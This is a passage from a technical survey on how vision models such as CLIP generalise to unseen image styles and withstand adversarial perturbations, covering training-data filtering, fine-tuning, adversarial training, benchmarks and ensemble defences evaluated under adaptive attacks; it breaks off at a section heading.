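The model trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so LAION-Natural was not simply worse data. It scored 22.0% on the original rendition sets, so stray photos in those sets had hidden part of the drop.

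CLIP did generalise to some extent. Guessing would score below 1%, and a model that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The true accuracy without any renditions in training may be a little below 17.8%, because a 98% threshold could let through about a million images that are not clearly natural.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in each training set, so some of the drop could come from missing objects instead of missing styles. The relative drop stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap. However, the largest models train on far more images, and nobody has run this experiment at that scale.

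### What this means for benchmarks and training data

Sketches and cartoons are no longer unseen domains for a model trained on unfiltered web images. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions such as these, and the estimate rises to about 14% when the classifiers use their ordinary thresholds. A high PACS score therefore does not show how such a model would handle a style missing from its training data.

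Results from networks pretrained on ImageNet are much less affected. Only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, and removing images that were not clearly natural did not significantly change the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the same test sets. There is more doubt about the networks pretrained on a billion or more images, which beat ensembles of ResNet-50s in the comparison by Arpit and colleagues. Some of their advantage may come from examples of the target styles in their pretraining data.

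The same experiment is also good evidence for broad training data. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered it on natural images by less than one point. The training objectives and ensembles in earlier sections usually gained one to four points, though on different tests. A developer who knows that a model will be used on sketches should therefore collect sketches for training. The paper's text recommends one rendition for every one to three natural images, but a figure caption reverses this ratio.

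Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether varied training data helps even with a style that nobody expects, which is harder to prepare for. They trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size with different mixtures of domains from DomainNet, then tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
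|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

The four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because the model learned that a sketch always shows one of those classes and wrongly chose them in the test, where they were among the possible answers. Sketches of unrelated objects did not cause this problem.

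Training on a variety of styles did not help with Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes scored 50.7% on doodles of those classes but 1.7% on doodles of the rest. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles largely separately from other images, so what it learned about a class from photos or paintings did not carry over to doodles.

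They also cite earlier evidence that CLIP's robustness depends mainly on its mix of training images, and much less on captions, the loss function or the number of images. In their own experiments, ordinary classifiers trained without captions also benefited from varied images. CLIP was still more accurate, so variety explains much of its advantage but perhaps not all.

### Testing models on unfamiliar data

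Training from scratch is the surest way to keep a domain out of a model, but it takes a lot of compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU hours to train 28 small models. *OODBench* (2026) calls finding data outside a model's training distribution "a fundamental challenge", and most recent studies use substitutes.

Teterwak and colleagues split five standard datasets by how well CLIP matched each image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. CLIPood, the best single fine-tuning method they tested, scored 84.7% on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones. A model also trained on the target domain scored 91.0% and 75.8%. The poorly matched images were therefore harder even with target-domain training, but the gap between the two models also grew, from 6 points to 19. This split measures what CLIP had learned rather than what it had seen. Similarity to the closest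 image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly, so a few similar images in that data do not guarantee high accuracy.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The less a dataset resembled ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76 between unfamiliarity and benefit. The correlation was −0.61 when they measured unfamiliarity from the class names alone, but only −0.10 when they measured it from the images alone, so we can infer little about new visual styles from this result.

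They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet by training it until its internal features for those images looked like its features for random noise. Accuracy on sketches was then 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model given the same extra training without the forgetting step. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so the procedure damaged general ability too. A model that has forgotten sketches may also differ from one that never saw any.

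The most recent of these tests, *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers unusual concepts instead of styles. It tested 37 models released between 2021 and 2025 on images of 560 concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. A model counted as recognising a concept if its match between image and caption exceeded a threshold set on ordinary pictures. Every model recognised fewer than 60% of the harder images. On these, models from 2022 averaged 48.4% and models from 2025 averaged 52.4%, with a dip in between.

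These figures may make the models look worse than they are. Luo and colleagues kept some wrongly labelled images from web searches, then built the harder set from images that an older CLIP model matched poorly to their labels. Teterwak and colleagues found that wrong labels were especially common among the worst-matched images in their own datasets, and removed those images. Luo and colleagues did not check the models' training data either, so their results cannot show which of the difficult concepts are new to the models.

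### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task, which can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. The table shows results from Teterwak and colleagues for CLIP models fine-tuned on source domains and tested on a held-out domain.

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 97.0% | 85.4% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
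| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 85.2% | 75.0% | 39.0% | 65.5% |
| Weight averaging along one run | 94.3% | 82.0% | 50.7% | 73.6% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the original model | 96.8% | 88.3% | 58.5% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 97.2% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 86.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy by nearly 12 points on PACS, where it was already excellent, but raised it on TerraIncognita, the wildlife-camera photos, where it was poor. Even the best method on TerraIncognita scored 34 points below a model trained on the target cameras, so pretraining had not removed the need for special methods or new data.

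Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, studied what fine-tuning changes inside CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses an image's representation as a few active features, many of which people can recognise, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Ordinary fine-tuning kept only 19% of CLIP's original features, while averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones kept 43%. The true share after ordinary fine-tuning may be higher than 19%, because an autoencoder fitted to the original model can miss features that have only changed direction.

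Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\,\|\Delta r-W\Delta s\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^{0}=0}|s_k|$$

Here Δ*r* is the change in an image's representation since pretraining, and Δ*s* is the change in its *p* feature strengths. The matrix *W* turns feature strengths back into a representation. The λ₁ penalty discourages changes that the original features cannot express, and the λ₂ penalty discourages activating features that were inactive for that image. To recognise a fire truck, the model can give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint", but adding a new feature increases the λ₂ penalty. Morelli and colleagues report that SAE-FT matches or beats the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. They add that a plain penalty on the size of Δ*r* already recovers most of the robustness.

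Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce accuracy on other domains. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Accuracy on unseen DomainNet styles closely followed accuracy on the training style. Unlike CLIP, this transformer could not classify the new images before fine-tuning, so it had no zero-shot accuracy to lose.

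Resistance to attack changed differently during training. On Caltech-256, a set of photos of everyday objects, accuracy under a weak attack (ε = 1/255) rose to about 25% after 400 training steps, then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on clean images climbed to around 90%. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy, whether on familiar or new domains, would have missed this decline.

Fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial examples can also weaken it on other data. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced CLIP's layers one after another with those of models adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Replacing the middle and deep layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy on photos of flowers, food and cars. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that robustness carries over better to other datasets when adversarial fine-tuning keeps CLIP's original image–caption loss. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*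 (2026) tested models on difficult natural images and found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

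## How does multi-domain training differ from adversarial training, and does either protect against both?

Multi-domain training and adversarial training both use more varied data than ordinary training on one source. Multi-domain training gets this variety from other data sources, while adversarial training generates it by attacking the current model.

### The objectives side by side

Let *D*ₑ be the distribution of source domain *e*, *N* the number of source domains, and *L* the loss of a network with parameters θ. The objectives are then

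$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average over domains:}\quad & \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\\
\text{worst domain:}\quad & \min_\theta\; \max_{e}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\\
\text{adversarial training:}\quad & \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

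The first is ERM with equal weight on each domain, and the second is group DRO. Group DRO and adversarial training both contain a maximum, but group DRO picks one domain for the whole dataset, while adversarial training picks a separate change δ for every image.

Suppose there are two images and two possible changes. Change A raises the loss on the first image to 2, change B raises the loss on the second to 2, and the loss is 0.1 for the other two pairings of image and change. Applying the same change to both images gives an average loss of 1.05. An attacker who chooses a change separately for each image can raise the average to 2.

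The two methods also differ in the number of variations involved. Multi-domain training on PACS uses three source domains at a time, whereas an attacker who moves each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image up or down by ε has 2^150,528 possible perturbations. No dataset could contain them all, so adversarial training has to search for the harmful ones.

Adversarial training only considers changes within ε, and going from a photo to a sketch changes most pixels by far more. A low adversarial loss on photos therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on sketches. A model trained on both domains can also have a low average loss and still be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to either kind of image.

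| | Multi-domain training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | What links image and label in the sources also holds in the target | The attacker stays within the bound, and new images resemble the training data |
| Main cost | Collecting and labelling data from several sources | Extra computation at every step, and usually lower clean accuracy |
| Left uncovered | Small changes chosen to cause errors | Large changes, such as a new style, and attacks outside the bound |

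The extra computation depends on the number of attack steps. With five steps, plus one calculation on the clean image and one on the altered copy, each update takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Model-based domain generalisation, a method in Robey's thesis, falls between multi-domain and adversarial training. It trains generative models on the source domains to learn how images vary between domains, then requires the classifier to be insensitive to every transformation these models can produce. As in adversarial training, there are infinitely many possible changes, but their range is learned from the data instead of set by a fixed ε. The method assumes that the inputs differ between domains but the rule linking input to label does not. It covers only the kinds of change that the generative models have learned, which are unlikely to include a small pattern designed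 to fool the classifier.

### Attacks on unseen domains

Alhamoud and colleagues measured how far each kind of protection extends. They trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on all but one domain of four DomainBed datasets, and tested them on both the source domains and the unseen one. They compared ERM with two forms of adversarial training. The first, PGD training, gives equal weight to the loss on each clean image and on an attacked copy. The second, TRADES, minimises

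$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The second term, with weight β = 3, penalises any difference between the network's predictions for the original and the altered image. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, with ε = 2/255 in both training and testing. Each figure is an average of four runs. The last three rows show results on the tissue images of Camelyon17, with four hospitals as sources and a fifth as the target.

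| Dataset | Training | Source, clean | Source, attacked | Unseen, clean | Unseen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ERM | 94.7% | 1.6% | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| | PGD | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| | TRADES | 91.2% | 79.9% | 72.3% | 58.0% |
| OfficeHome | ERM | 77.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| | PGD | 72.0% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| | TRADES | 69.1% | 54.5% | 48.5% | 35.8% |
| VLCS | ERM | 84.3% | 0.0% | 74.6% | 0.0% |
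| | PGD | 79.7% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 47.1% |
| | TRADES | 78.6% | 63.0% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| TerraIncognita | ERM | 86.7% | 0.0% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| | PGD | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| | TRADES | 69.8% | 58.6% | 25.3% | 5.5% |
| Hospitals | ERM | 97.5% | 0.4% | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| | PGD | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |
| | TRADES | 93.6% | 85.9% | 90.5% | 67.6% |

Training on several domains gave almost no protection against attack. ERM's accuracy under attack never exceeded 1.6%, even on the domains used for training. Alhamoud and colleagues did not attack networks trained with IRM, CORAL or the other domain-label objectives. Those objectives also include no search for small, harmful changes to the input, so there is little reason to expect a different result.

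Adversarial training on the source domains gave some protection on unseen ones, but the amount varied widely. Robust accuracy can fall on a new domain because the network misclassifies more clean images, or because attacks overturn more of its correct answers. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy separates these causes, since it gives the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. For PGD training on PACS, this share was 82% on the source domains and 75% on the unseen one. If it had stayed at 82%, robust accuracy on the unseen domain would have been 61.6% instead of 56.7%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 14 of the 19 points lost, and weaker resistance to attack for the other five.

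The surviving share fell similarly on OfficeHome (from 73% to 65%) and VLCS (from 74% to 68%). On TerraIncognita, the wildlife-camera photos, it fell from 74% to 14% at new camera locations. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, which fairly describes the other three DomainBed datasets but not TerraIncognita.

In the hospital test, PGD training lowered clean accuracy at the unseen hospital by only 2.2 points, perhaps because, as Alhamoud and colleagues suggest, the differences between hospitals resemble small pixel changes. Resistance held up less well, with the surviving share falling from 87% to 67%. The 61.0% robust accuracy is also modest for a task with only two possible answers, tumour or no tumour. On a balanced test set, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack.

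Methods that were more robust on the source domains were usually also more robust on the unseen one. At the smaller perturbation limit, TRADES beat PGD training on both in all five datasets. The researchers also tested a larger limit, ε = 4/255, on the four DomainBed datasets. At that limit, PGD training beat TRADES on PACS, scoring 66.4% on the sources and 45.5% on the unseen domain, compared with 53.1% and 35.2% for TRADES. The only exception to the pattern was OfficeHome at the larger limit, where the differences were well within the variation between runs.

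All of these adversarially trained networks learned from several source domains, so the experiment doesn't show whether robustness would have carried over less well from a single domain. It also didn't include the common perturbation limit of 8/255.

#### Guaranteed radii

AutoAttack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Alhamoud and colleagues therefore also used randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee. The method adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If at least a share *p* of noisy copies get that answer, with *p* above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

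$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is 0.32. In practice *p* is an estimate, here from 100,000 noisy copies per image, so the guarantee itself has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

This radius limits the total change to the image, so it isn't comparable with ε. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 3.0, nearly ten times the radius in the example.

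On PACS, the average certified radius was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain than in the source domains. The researchers say this average includes only correctly classified images, so it doesn't reflect the loss of accuracy. They attribute the small difference to noise tolerance, which carries over between domains. Under strong noise (σ = 0.5), a network trained without noise correctly classified 21.2% of images from the unseen domain, compared with 68.7% for one trained with noise. Certified accuracy fell four times as much at the unseen hospital as on PACS.

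Visual similarity poorly predicted how well the guarantees carried over. By a standard measure, photos were the PACS domain least like the other three. Yet when photos were the unseen domain, the average certified radius against horizontal or vertical image shifts was slightly larger than in the source domains.

### Does training against attacks help with ordinary shift?

In every dataset above, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen domain. For PGD training, the drop ranged from 2.2 points at the unseen hospital to 16.6 points on TerraIncognita. Earlier studies had found that adversarially trained networks are better starting points for new tasks, but Alhamoud and colleagues point out that developers in those studies could fine-tune on data from the new task, which domain generalisation does not allow.

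The effect may depend on which features are easiest to learn. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simple model with two features. One, like the shape of a waterbird, always agrees with the label. The other, misleading feature, like a background of water, agrees with the label in most of the training data but only half of the test data. They trained a linear classifier, used it to attack the training data, and trained a second classifier on the altered data.

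A simplified calculation shows why the outcome can go either way. An ℓ∞ attack weakens each feature's agreement with the label by the same amount, ε. Suppose the bird's shape has strength 3, and the background has strength 1 and agrees with the label in 95% of images, so its average agreement is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the shape's agreement from 3 to 2.5 and the background's from 0.9 to 0.4, so the background falls from 30% of the shape's strength to 16%. Training on the attacked images should make the classifier rely more on the shape.

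If the strengths are the other way round, the shape's strength falls from 1 to 0.5 and the background's from 2.7 to 2.2. The background is now 4.4 times as strong as the shape, up from 2.7 times, so the classifier should rely more on the background.

This agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings. On heavily biased data, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the misleading feature when the reliable one was easier to learn, but could increase it when the misleading one was easier. On moderately biased data, the perturbations helped in a broad range of cases. Earlier work had described the relation as a simple trade-off. Wang and colleagues' results come from linear classifiers and artificial data, though standard adversarial training on the same data behaved similarly. Developers working with real images rarely know in advance which feature is easier to learn.

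*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for audio and cites several earlier studies that found gains under other shifts. Adversarial training also did well on corrupted photos in Yeo and colleagues' tests of cross-domain ensembles. The record is mixed, possibly because tolerance of small changes helps when a new source differs mainly in noise or recording conditions but is little use when the style or setting changes.

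### What happens to robustness after a shift

Most adversarially trained models learn from a single dataset. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 of them, including 187 from earlier work. They first measured robust accuracy on the original test set. They then applied the attack assumed in training to new data, which included images with 15 kinds of corruption and four other collections with the same classes. Separately, they applied six other attacks to the original test images.

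Li and colleagues used the MM5 attack because running AutoAttack for every combination would have taken too much computation. MM5 gave similar results about 32 times as fast. The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points, for each of their three settings. An ℓ₂ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change to the input.

| Training data and attack limit | Fall on new data | Fall under new attacks | Average |
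|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The 42-point fall is partly due to the size of the new attacks. One of them could change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. A change that large has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the limit used in training.

Some failures were also much more severe than the averages suggest. In the first setting, robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog and by 38 on CIFAR10-R, a collection of renditions. Gaussian noise lowered it by only 9 points on average, but by 46 for one model that ranked fairly high on ordinary test images.

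#### The linear relation

For most kinds of new data, robust accuracy after the shift follows a straight line:

$$r_{\text{new}}\approx a+b\,r_{\text{original}}$$

The linear fit for robustness usually explains more than 90% of the variation between models. Researchers had already found a similar line for clean accuracy, but the robustness result doesn't simply follow from it, because there is usually a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, according to the OODRobustBench website.

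Two models from the CIFAR-10 ranking give a rough estimate of the line. Under attack, the most robust model scored 70.7% on the original test set and 44.4% on the new data, while a much weaker one scored 43.3% and 25.3%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.70, so each extra point of robustness on the original test set corresponds to about 0.7 points on the new data. Extended to perfect robustness on the original test set, the line reaches 65% on the new data.

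Li and colleagues made the same calculation with all their models and predicted ceilings of 66%, 71% and 43% in the three settings. For robustness to new attacks, the predicted ceilings are 52%, 35% and 52%. The return is far smaller for some shifts. For example, when fog is added to ImageNet photos, ten extra points of original robustness add only about one point of robustness on the foggy photos.

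They describe these results as diminishing returns, because the most robust models lose the most points. But a straight line means a constant return, and the stronger of the two models in the example kept 63% of its original robustness, compared with 58% for the weaker one. The ceilings are less certain than the slopes, because they come from extending the line some 30 points beyond the best CIFAR-10 model, and the models that depart from the line are mostly strong ones.

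Robustness to one kind of attack can be a poor guide to robustness to another. Models that resisted ℓ∞ attacks better also tended to resist larger ℓ∞ attacks and an attack that alters colours. But resistance to ℓ∞ attacks was almost unrelated to resistance to StAdv, which moves parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. A few adversarial training methods did much better against new attacks than the trend across models predicts. One of them ranked 70th on the original test and third after the shifts.

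Clean accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set did not predict robustness on the new data, as the next table shows. The first row is ordinary PGD training. CARD-Deck and PLAT were two of the leading methods on a public ranking for corrupted images.

| Method | Original data, clean | New data, clean | Original data, attacked | New data, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
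| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The networks differ in design, so the table isn't an exact comparison of training methods. CARD-Deck's accuracy on the new clean images was 19 percentage points higher than PGD training's, but it classified almost none of them correctly under attack. Adding a domain objective to adversarial training did not solve the problem either. A method from *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022), which treats different attacks as domains, scored 26.2% under attack on the new data.

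### Can generated domains protect against attack?

Some evidence appears to contradict the finding that more domains bring no resistance. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to add synthetic training images that fill the gaps between domains. The generator made a version of each source image in the style of every source domain, so three source domains yielded four times as many images. They then trained with ERM on the enlarged dataset.

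With settings chosen on source data, this raised average clean accuracy on PACS from 85.5% to 88.5%, and clean accuracy on unseen sketches from 79.3% to 84.8%. Some of the gain may come from the generator's training data, because a generator trained on web images has probably seen many sketches. Hemati and colleagues found near-copies of images from the unseen domain among the synthetic ones, although the generator had received no description of that domain.

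They also tested the networks under attack, with sketches as the only target domain. Networks trained on the synthetic images stayed more accurate than those trained with standard augmentation or Mixup. The researchers conclude that their method makes networks more robust to attack.

The test is too weak to support much of that conclusion. It used the one-step fast gradient attack at several strengths and PGD with different numbers of steps, but not AutoAttack. Hemati and colleagues don't state the limit ε for PGD, and they published the results only as curves, which makes the size of the gain hard to judge. They also didn't test an adversarially trained network, so we can't compare the gain with that of an established defence.

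The networks also started from different clean accuracies. In the benchmark results, one network classifies 79.3% of clean sketches correctly and another 84.8%. If an attack overturned 90% of each network's correct answers, the second would still score higher, at 8.5% against 7.9%, without being any more robust. A convincing test would report the share of correct answers that survive AutoAttack at a stated ε. The ERM networks of Alhamoud and colleagues, trained on three real domains, kept almost none of their correct answers at ε = 2/255, so a substantial effect would be easy to see.

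The evidence is better for using generated images within adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Li and colleagues' ranking, which scored 70.7% on the original test set, was trained this way. They found that extra training images improved robustness both before and after a shift, and that real images had no clear advantage over generated ones on new data. The generated images give the attack more examples to work on, but the model still becomes resistant by training on the harmful changes the attack finds.

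## Does an ensemble withstand an attacker who knows its design?

Adversarial training makes a network resistant to attack by training it on inputs altered to fool it. An ensemble might get similar protection from disagreement among its members. If they rely on different features, a change that fools one may not fool the others, so the attacker has to find a single change that fools most of them. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a geometric account in which the set of changes that fool most members gets smaller as the members differ more.

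Researchers have built many ensembles on this principle and reported high robust accuracy for them. Attacks designed for each specific ensemble have usually removed most of that accuracy, though sometimes not all of it.

### How much disagreement protects an average

Suppose an ensemble has eight linear classifiers like the one used earlier to explain attacks, each with 1,000 weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and a score of 1 for the example input. Changing each input value by up to 8/255 can lower one classifier's score by 1.57, which takes it below zero and flips its answer from "yes" to "no".

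An ensemble that averages the eight scores behaves like a single linear classifier with the members' average weights. If the signs of the weights are independent, positive and negative weights partly cancel. The eight signs for each input are like eight coin tosses, in which the numbers of heads and tails differ by 2.19 on average, so the averaged weight has a typical size of 0.05 × 2.19/8, or 0.0137. The attacker's best possible change lowers the averaged score by 1,000 × 8/255 × 0.0137, or about 0.43, so the answer stays "yes".

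Now suppose that 60% of the inputs have weights with the same sign in all eight classifiers, and the other 40% have independent signs. The weights with the same sign don't cancel, so the best change now lowers the score by 1.57 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.273), or about 1.11, and flips the answer.

The table gives the largest drop in the averaged score for other cases. Any drop above 1 flips the answer.

| Weights with the same sign in every member | 1 classifier | 2 classifiers | 8 classifiers | No limit on number |
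|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.25 |

When members share 60% of their weights, an ensemble needs about 70 of them to bring the drop below 1. Above 64%, no number of members is enough. Even fully independent members only increase the size of the change an attacker needs, from about 5/255 for one classifier to 19/255 for eight.

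The calculation assumes that the averaged score is still 1 before the attack. For members with independent weights to reach that score, the input would have to contain eight unrelated sets of evidence for the right answer, and real images may not contain that many. If developers make some members rely on weaker evidence and the averaged score falls to 0.4, an attack that lowers it by 0.43 succeeds even though the weights are independent.

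Networks trained for the same task also tend to learn the same features. If a pattern of pixels often appears with the label "dog" in the training data, training increases its weight in every member, whatever the member's random initialization. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, mapped the internal features of three separately trained networks and found that the features had similar distributions. Separately built language models may also learn the same features.

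Ordinary ensembles fail as this predicts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) averaged ten ResNet-18 networks in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The ensemble was more robust than a single network at every attack strength, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to about 0% at the usual limit of 8/255. Philippon and Gagné (2023) got the same result with ensembles of 6 and 16 networks at almost the same limit in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*.

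| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Unaltered images | One-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84.4% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of 6 | 89.9% | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of 16 | 90.9% | 45.3% | 0.0% |

Anyone who had run only the one-step attack would have concluded that ensembling more than doubled robustness.

### How a weakness can stay hidden

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. This can happen even if nobody intended it.

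For example, multiplying all the linear classifier's weights by 20 changes neither its answers nor the smallest change that flips each answer, but it raises the score of the example input from 1 to 20. The usual logistic function turns a score of 20 into a probability of about 0.999999998, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the function is *p*(1 − *p*), so the calculated gradient is zero. An attack that follows this gradient never changes the input, so the classifier appears perfectly robust.

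Masking can also come from a loss with many small bumps, or from random steps that change the gradient each time it is computed. Ensembles are especially prone to masking because they add a step that combines their members' outputs, and a vote or median passes on much less gradient information than an average.

One warning sign of masking is robust accuracy that stays above the level of guessing when the attacker's limit, ε, is large enough to erase the image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, for example, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. Another warning sign is accuracy that keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, which means the original test stopped too soon. The attack on the cross-domain ensemble of Yeo and colleagues used too few steps to rule this out.

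### Training the members to disagree

Pang and colleagues tried to create disagreement during training with adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which leaves the members free to agree on the correct class but encourages them to differ about the wrong ones. If the correct class is "dog", three networks might each give it a probability of 70% and spread the remaining 30% over a different group of wrong classes. Pang and colleagues expected that a change to the input that pushed one network towards "cat" would then be less likely to push the others the same way.

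All *K* members train together to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k(x,y)\;-\;\alpha\,H(\bar F)\;-\;\beta\,\log\det\big(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\big)$$

*L*ₖ is the ordinary loss of member *k*, and *H* is the entropy of the averaged probabilities F̄. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Each column of M̃ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when all the columns are at right angles and 0 when two of them are identical.

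For two members, the determinant equals 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their columns of wrong-class probabilities. If the members assign three wrong classes the probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0), *c* is 0.8 and the determinant is 0.36. If they assign (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0), the determinant is 1. The entropy term is necessary because, without it, the best solution has every member assign 100% probability to the correct class, leaving none for the wrong classes.

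Pang and colleagues tested an ensemble of three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. ADP lowered the ensemble's error on unaltered images from 6.78% to 6.56% and added about 10% to the training time. Under PGD with ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, the ADP ensemble's robust accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. PGD had been slightly less effective than a version that starts from the original image, although PGD's random start normally helps. This may be because the attack took ten steps of ε/10, which can move a pixel by at most ε, but a pixel that starts at one end of the allowed range has to move 2ε to reach the other.

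Using the released networks, they tripled the attack's step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts on each image. They then added an attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original. After several repetitions, no image was still classified correctly.

They took it as a warning sign that ADP had scored 30.4% at ε = 0.02, above the 27.8% of an adversarially trained model. This sign is weaker than it looks because the two figures come from different attacks. Under PGD, the adversarially trained model in the original paper scored 32.8%, ahead of ADP. The final result doesn't depend on this comparison.

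The linear example suggests why ADP offered so little real protection. An attacker struggles to change an averaged score when the members respond differently to the same change in the input. But ADP compares the members' outputs on unaltered images, and it is designed to keep them in agreement on the correct class. Given a picture of a dog, two networks can rank the wrong classes differently and still both become less confident in "dog" when the same pixels change.

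Later methods act more directly on how members respond to changes. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists several, including GAL, which tries to reduce the overlap between the harmful directions of different members. TRS pushes the members' gradients towards right angles to each other. It also makes the networks smoother, because gradients that point in different directions at the original image may line up a short distance away. DVERGE bases its measure of diversity on shared vulnerability, according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026). *Learning from Peers* treats such methods as part of ensemble adversarial training, so the protection no longer has to come from disagreement alone.

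Tramèr and colleagues also tested an ensemble whose three networks stored numbers at different precisions and decided by majority vote. They tried a simple attack on the average of the three outputs rather than the vote. They expected to need a better attack, but this one reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

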